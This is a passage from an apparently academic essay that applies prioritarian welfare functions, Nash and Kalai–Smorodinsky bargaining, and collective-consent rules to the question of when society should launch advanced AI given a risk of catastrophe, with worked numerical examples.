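Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophes seem worse than separate deaths mainly because the loss of one generation may prevent the next from existing. He sets this worry aside by assuming a fixed population that already includes all future people. That is reasonable for most accidents, but not for extinction, which would prevent future people from existing. So the critic's argument is strong for anyone who cares about future generations, but much weaker for someone who cares only about people now alive. Such a person may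 find the certain deaths horrible because a few people gain enormously while nearly everyone else dies, which does not happen under the shared risk. The critic tried to remove such differences by choosing the survivors at random, in whole groups of family and friends, but this leaves the unequal outcomes that Bostrom mentioned in his reply.

The weight given to very large gains also matters for catastrophes that some people survive. Bostrom says the tolerable probability of building a misaligned AI could be as high as 100% on his assumptions, since it might not kill everyone. If the survivors had 1,400 years each, the plain sum would favour going ahead as long as about 3% of people survived. Under Fleurbaey's rule with a square root, at least 17% would have to survive.

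### From small inequalities to enormous gains

A planner who wants to limit Ines's influence has reason to choose a bounded function, but bounded functions have odd effects when everyone is well off. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2023) show that a mild dislike of small inequalities can commit a prioritarian to rejecting almost any large gain.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 years left, and a policy would take half a year from Ann and give Bob one more. A prioritarian might reasonably reject it. If she does, she must count the step from 100 to 101 years for less than the step from 99.5 to 100. If she would also reject the policy when both have 101 years left, she must count the step from 101 to 102 for less than the step from 100.5 to 101. Because g gets flatter, the half-year from 100.5 to 101 counts for at most half as much as the whole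 year from 100 to 101.

Bob's second extra year is therefore worth less than half as much as his first. If she would reject the policy at every level, his third is worth less than half as much as his second, and so on, so all the years he could gain are together worth less than twice his first. She must then refuse to take a single year from Ann even if Bob would gain a million years.

A similar result holds even if her dislike of inequality is much weaker. If she would always refuse to take 0.9 years from one person to give another a full year, she must also refuse to take eight years from one person to give another any number of years, however large. Limiting this refusal to people who are not too well off helps only a little. If she would refuse to take 0.75 years from one person to give another a full year at every level up to 100 years, she must prefer a world where everyone has 75 years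 to one where half have 55 and half have 1.67 million.

The bounded function in the first table has the same problem. A planner who uses 1 − e^(−x/40) will refuse to take 0.98 years from one person to give a full year to another who is equally well off. That looks harmless, but if two people each have 500 years left, she will also refuse to take 28 years from one to give the other a million years. With the square root, a gain of about 29 years would justify the same loss. The square root avoids the absurd result because it has no upper bound, and for the same reason it lets Ines accept a risk of 83.1% on everyone's behalf if the others share her hopes.

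Some egalitarians prefer to weight people by rank. The best-off person's well-being might get a weight of 1, the next person's 3, the next person's 5 and so on, however large the gaps between them. With these weights, the threshold for the hundred people is 23.3%. One Ines among 99 Ottos would raise it only to 33.5%, compared with 45.5% under the plain sum of years, because the best-off person gets so little weight. But if half the population were like her, the threshold would be 89.9%.

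Nebel and Stefánsson find that rank weights can lead to even more extreme results. Suppose that, for every pair of neighbours in a ranking of 10,000 people, a planner would refuse to take 0.9 units from the worse-off person to give 1 unit to the better-off one. She must then refuse to take two units from half the population even if the other half would each gain more than 10^229 units. The weights 1, 3, 5 avoid this only because they make small inequalities matter very little except among the very best off.

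Nebel and Stefánsson see their results as some support for utilitarianism, though they hope someone will find a better theory. A prioritarian can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about a million years of life, so a strange verdict about such numbers is no reason to give up a sensible verdict about small inequalities. But 1,400 years is also far beyond anyone's experience, so someone who distrusts intuitions about very long lives cannot rely on them to decide how much Ines's gain should count.

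## Bargaining over the pace of AI from a pause

Prioritarian functions change how much a gain counts, but they still need a common scale. Bargaining theory needs no common scale because it starts from what each person would get without an agreement, which economists call the disagreement point. If nobody may launch advanced AI without general consent, the disagreement point is the pause.

### The Nash solution

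The best-known rule for such problems comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in several ways that benefit them both. His solution is the agreement that gives the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one.

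In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings but have no money. In one swap, Bill gains 14 units of utility and Jack gains 4. If Bill also hands over a ball, which he values at 2 and Jack at 1, their gains become 12 and 5. Handing it over lowers the sum of their gains from 18 to 17 but raises the product from 56 to 60, so Nash's solution includes the ball.

Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences. But the sums become 54 without the ball and 62 with it, so a utilitarian would change her mind. The products become 560 and 600, so the second swap still has the larger product. A change of unit multiplies every product by the same number, so it cannot affect which one is largest.

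Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** No other available agreement is better for both people.
- **Symmetry.** If the possible gains look the same from either side, both people gain equally.
- **Independence.** Ruling out agreements that the two would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.
- **Invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of a person's utility leaves the outcome unchanged.

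To prove this, he chooses units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No other agreement can then have gains totaling more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1. In the larger, symmetrical set of all gains that add up to at most 2, efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 each. By independence, this must also be the solution for the smaller set of available agreements.

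Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found that Nash's solution can be derived by replacing the assumption of efficiency with the condition that nobody ends up worse off than without an agreement. This condition strongly affects the AI decision.

### A veto for the most cautious person

Suppose society can only go ahead or pause. If the probability of catastrophe is p, anyone whose r is below p loses from going ahead, whatever unit measures the loss, and will refuse. A lottery between going ahead and pausing doesn't help, since it makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it. For the hundred people, sixty of whom accept at most 1%, the threshold is therefore 1%. If someone with an r of one in a million joined them, the threshold would fall to one in a million.

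The rule gives a very different answer if we measure gains from catastrophe. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed a welfare function of this kind, which multiplies everyone's gains over an outcome that is bad for all. Going ahead is then worth 1 − p to each person and the pause is worth 1 − r, so at the threshold:

(1 − p\*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99⁶⁰ × 0.9³⁰ × 0.03¹⁰

1 − p\* = 0.678

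p\* = 32.2%

The threshold is 1 minus the geometric mean of people's values of 1 − r. The ex ante rule with a logarithm gives the same threshold, because the option with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. Adding a person with an r of one in a million would lower the threshold only to 31.9%, and adding one with an r of 99.9999% would raise it to 40.6%.

The threshold now depends on the choice of origin, as it depended before on the choice of unit. Measuring gains from a lottery with equal chances of catastrophe and the pause gives a threshold of 21.0%. If the pause has a 90% chance in that lottery, the threshold is 7.5%, and it approaches 1% as the chance approaches 100%.

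According to Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nash's conditions also lead to different results when people measure their sacrifices from an ideal outcome instead of their gains over no agreement. Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, characterizes a rule for problems with no disagreement point that selects the reference point together with the solution. But in the AI decision, people who disagree about the risk have good reason to disagree about the reference point too.

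### Choosing a launch date

People who would veto an immediate launch may accept a later one if safety research makes the AI less dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and falls continuously at a rate of 25% a year, so that after t years it is:

p(t) = 20% × e^(−0.25t)

Mira is dying. Her mortality rate is 1 per year, which gives her one year to live on average, and her r is 97%. Jonas is healthy, with a mortality rate of 0.025 and an r of 5%. If society launches after t years, their lives until then are the same as under a permanent pause. Each has a probability of e^(−mt) of still being alive at the launch, where m is the mortality rate, and anyone who is alive gains r − p(t). Each person's expected gain over a permanent pause is therefore:

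e^(−mt) × (r − p(t))

We can measure these gains in points, with 100 points between catastrophe and success. With an immediate launch, Mira gains 97 − 20 = 77 points and Jonas loses 15, so the range-normalized sum is 62. Waiting four months would lower Mira's gain by about 21 points. No delay can benefit Jonas enough to offset that loss, because even his favourite date, 15.1 years from now, is only 18 points better for him than an immediate launch. The sum is therefore largest if society launches at once.

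The Nash solution requires both to gain. Jonas gains only when the risk is below 5%, which takes ln(4)/0.25 = 5.5 years. After that, each further month makes the launch safer for him but lowers Mira's chance of living to see it. The product is largest when her gain is shrinking at the same percentage rate as his is growing. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives:

0.25p/(0.97 − p) + 0.25p/(0.05 − p) = 1 + 0.025

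The solution is p = 4.0%. The risk falls to that level after ln(0.2/0.0401)/0.25 = 6.4 years, when Mira has about a 1 in 600 chance of still being alive.

Rescaling Jonas's utility would not change this date, but the date that maximises the sum would move from an immediate launch to a wait of about 15 years if the utility gap between catastrophe and success were more than 4.25 times as large for him as for Mira. Adding more people like Jonas has the same effect, and an immediate launch maximises the sum only if more than 19% of the population are like Mira. With one Mira and 99 people like Jonas, the sum is highest after a wait of 15.1 years and the Nash product after 13.9, so the two rules nearly agree when the dying are a small minority.

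Nash also lets people agree to a lottery. Mira and Jonas can both do better under one with an 8.6% chance of an immediate launch and a 15.1-year wait otherwise.

| Rule | Launch | Risk at launch | Mira's gain | Jonas's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range-normalized sum | Now | 20% | 77 | −15 |
| Nash product, no lotteries | After 6.4 years | 4.0% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Nash product, lotteries allowed | 8.6% chance of now, otherwise after 15.1 years | 20% or 0.5% | 6.6 | 1.6 |

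The lottery gives Mira a small chance of a cure and Jonas an excellent chance of his favourite date. But if the draw selected an immediate launch, Jonas would face four times the risk he is willing to accept and would want to break the agreement. A government seems unlikely to hold him to it, so the date they would agree on without a lottery may be the more realistic prediction.

### Caution as a bargaining advantage

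Risk aversion usually weakens a bargainer. Suppose two patients must agree how to share a safe medicine that can provide 30 extra years of life in total, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. One patient is neutral towards risk, and the other's utility is the square root of her extra years. The Nash solution gives 20 years to the first and 10 to the second, because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

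Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally when people bargain over outcomes that involve no risk. They proved the same for a rival rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), which gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain she could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off. It replaces Nash's independence condition with a monotonicity condition, which roughly requires that a person not lose when her opportunities improve. Under this rule, the patients would get 18.5 and 11.5 years, so the cautious one gets a little more than under Nash's rule but still less than half.

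Without lotteries, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Mira and Jonas a launch after 6.7 years, when each gets about a third of their largest possible gain. Suppose a treaty forbids any pause longer than seven years. The Nash date stays at 6.4 years, because the treaty removes only dates that Nash's rule would not have selected. The Kalai–Smorodinsky date moves from 6.7 to 6.2 years, because Jonas has lost his best options. If lotteries are allowed and there is no treaty, both rules give an 8.6% chance of an immediate launch.

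Unlike an agreement to share a medicine, an agreement to launch an AI can kill people. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement might leave a bargainer worse off than no agreement. The more she dislikes risk, the better the terms she needs before she will accept.

In the timing example, Jonas's attitude to risk affects the Nash date much more than Mira's, which has almost no effect. If Jonas were more cautious, with an r of 2.5%, the Nash date without lotteries would move from 6.4 to 9.2 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 4% to 2%. If Mira's r were 50% instead of 97%, the date would still be about 6.4 years, because Jonas's limit rules out every date that would benefit her much.

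Jonas therefore has a reason to exaggerate. He would nearly triple his gain by claiming an r of 2.5% when his true limit is 5%, and he would get his favourite date by claiming about 0.6%. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that both people fully know each other's preferences, which is unrealistic for a whole society.

A person's attitude to ordinary risks may be a poor guide to her strength as a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the 1981 result is fragile. A person can be more risk-averse than another about almost every gamble and still bargain harder, as long as she is bolder about gambles that might end in a breakdown of talks or something about as bad. Under Nash's rule, her bargaining strength depends on her attitude to risks that involve bad outcomes.

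### When the alternative is a race

A pause is the right disagreement point only if it is what would happen without an agreement. Nash's model assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without that person's consent. A company that launches a dangerous AI on its own violates this assumption because it affects others without their consent. Powell (1996) considers bargaining in which one side can impose a settlement, as when a party leaves a coalition government to force new elections or a state uses its army to change a border.

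If the default is to go ahead, the veto passes from the most cautious person to the boldest. A pause then needs everyone's agreement, and the ten people with an r of 97% refuse it whenever the risk is below 97%. The threshold for the hundred people rises from 1% to 97%, although nobody's preferences have changed. In the timing example, if society would otherwise launch today at a 20% risk, Mira would refuse any delay.

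A race might also be more dangerous than a careful launch. Suppose the race would lead to an immediate launch with a 50% risk, while cooperation would reduce the risk to 20%. Mira and Jonas would then each gain 30 points from cooperating. Mira would accept a delay of at most about six months, and the Nash solution would be to launch at once. Jonas would be better off than in the race but 15 points worse off than under a pause.

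Even a pause that society has agreed on may not last. Bostrom warns that developers might move their work underground or to less cooperative countries, and that governments might cheat on a treaty. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Suppose a pause is equally likely to last or to collapse at once into a race with a 20% risk. To someone with an r of 1%, this prospect is worth 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.895, so she would accept a careful launch with a risk of up to 10.5%. Because she is still the most cautious of the hundred people, the group's threshold also rises to 10.5%.

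Economists have studied where to place the disagreement point by modelling negotiations as a series of offers and counter-offers. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) model two reasons to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will break down. Each reason has its own model, and in both the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small.

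*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a later survey, describes three ways in which people can fail to agree: someone leaves to pursue their best alternative, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks go on forever. If fear of a breakdown is the main pressure to agree, the disagreement point is what people get after a breakdown. If impatience is the main pressure, the disagreement point is what they get if the talks never end, and more patient people have more bargaining power. A person's best alternative matters only if it is better for them than the bargain they would otherwise get.

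Under the survey's formula for impatient bargainers, a person's bargaining power is inversely proportional to their discount rate. If we use mortality rates as rough substitutes for discount rates, Jonas has 40 times as much power as Mira. Giving his gain an exponent of 40 in the Nash product lengthens the wait before launch from 6.4 to 12.7 years. This result is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that delay only makes agreements worse, whereas here the AI becomes safer while they talk. But it shows that real negotiations may be even worse for the dying than Nash's rule is.

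People can also try to change the disagreement point. In a 1953 model by Nash that the survey describes, each side first makes a binding threat about what it will do if talks fail, and these threats set the disagreement point. A company could threaten to race, and a government could threaten to ban its product. Such threats work only if the other side believes they will be carried out. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) makes the outcome depend on both the status quo and the threat point. This suits a situation where people live without advanced AI today but expect a race if they cannot agree.

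These theories try to predict what rational people would settle for. Binmore and colleagues say that their approach has only peripheral relevance to whether an agreement is just. A theory may correctly predict a launch date that reflects a company's ability to race, or Mira's inability to wait, and that date may still be unfair. Someone who uses the Nash solution as a moral rule has to argue that people are entitled to what they would get at the disagreement point. This is easier to argue when the disagreement point is a pause than when it is a race that endangers everybody.

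### Making agreement easier

Early access to new medicines, which made a pause less bad for Vera, would also give Mira more time to wait. If it lowered her mortality rate from 1 to 0.1 per year, she would live another ten years on average. Her r would fall from 97% to 70%, because success would still be worth about 33 years to her. Without lotteries, the Nash date would move from 6.4 to 10.1 years, but her chance of surviving until the launch would rise from about 0.2% to 37%. Maximizing the range-normalized sum would mean launching after 2.6 years instead of immediately. Jonas would face a lower risk under either rule.

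Bostrom makes a similar point about society as a whole. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching the AI. That wait would cause about as many additional deaths as a wait of less than ten years at today's mortality rates. But he doubts that medicine could lower death rates quickly before highly advanced AI arrives, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most patients.

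Supporters of going ahead could also try to win over the cautious with a larger share of the benefits. At a 5% risk, someone with an r of 1% would agree if success were worth 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 to her instead of 1. The AI's ordinary benefits raise her utility only from 0.99 to 1, so her benefit from success would have to be about five times as large. At a 20% risk, it would have to be about 25 times as large, and more money may never be worth that much to her.

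When people can pay each other, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the largest total gain in money, with that gain divided equally. This holds if each person values every dollar about equally over the amounts involved. But measuring gains in money brings back a common unit, and with it the bias that Brekke found in cost-benefit analysis.

### Collective consent

Some rules require less than unanimity but still let a minority block an option it finds unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. Each person reports a utility for every option and says which ones she finds acceptable. Society may then consent to any number of options, including none, and decides later which to carry out.

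The simplest rule requires a minimum share of people to accept an option. Suppose each of the hundred people accepts going ahead only if it is at least as good for them as the pause. The threshold is then 10% if the required share is 40%, and 1% if the required share is any higher. Dong and colleagues prove that such rules are the only ones that judge each option separately and meet a few basic fairness conditions.

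Requiring a set share of people to accept an option ignores how bad the option is for those who reject it. The second rule, the disapproval veto core, takes this into account without comparing utilities between people. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the group is large enough. The lower all its members rank the option, the smaller the group can be. For example, a group with 30% of the population can block an option its members all find unacceptable if they all prefer more than 70% of the listed options to it.

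The rule can pass an option that hardly anyone accepts if its opponents do not agree on enough better ones. To prevent this, a stricter version, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the number of opponents in the group with the number of people who accept the option, not with the whole population. This ensures that at least half the population accepts every option that passes.

When the only options are going ahead and pausing, blocking either one takes more than half the population under the first version and more than a third under the second. The sixty most cautious people can therefore block any risk above 1% under both versions. A single person with an r of one in a million cannot block going ahead, although she would decide the outcome under unanimity. In the society where sixty people accept a risk of 99%, thirty accept 90% and ten accept 3%, the threshold is 99% under the first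 version and 90% under the second, so neither version protects the ten.

Smaller groups can block an option when the list of options is longer. Suppose the list contains a permanent pause and ten launch dates. Ten people in a hundred can then block an option if they all rank it last and find it unacceptable. Ten cautious people could rule out an immediate launch, and ten dying people could rule out a permanent pause, leaving the dates in between. This is closer to bargaining than a vote for or against AI would be. But with one fewer date on the list, neither group could block anything under the first version, so the result depends on how finely the list divides the options.

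The researchers tested their rules on five sets of data, including people's ratings of AI answers to ethical questions, surveys about elections and judgments about who should receive a kidney. In 37 of 60 kidney cases, a simple majority rule allowed an option that a minority should have been able to block. The disapproval veto core allowed options with less than majority support in all 60. The approval-weighted version avoided both errors in all five data sets. The researchers also tested a form of relative utilitarianism that allows an option if its average utility is above people's average standard for accepting one. For the hundred people, this rule gives the same 13.3% threshold as before. In 27 of the kidney cases, it failed to protect minorities.

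None of these data concern a risk that could kill everyone. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully, but Jonas could gain a veto by calling a risk unacceptable when he merely dislikes it.

These rules can also leave society with no option it consents to. At a 5% risk, sixty of the hundred people prefer the pause and forty prefer going ahead. If each group finds the other's choice unacceptable, the approval-weighted version rejects both. Society still has to do one or the other, and which it does depends on whether developers may continue until someone stops them or must wait for permission.
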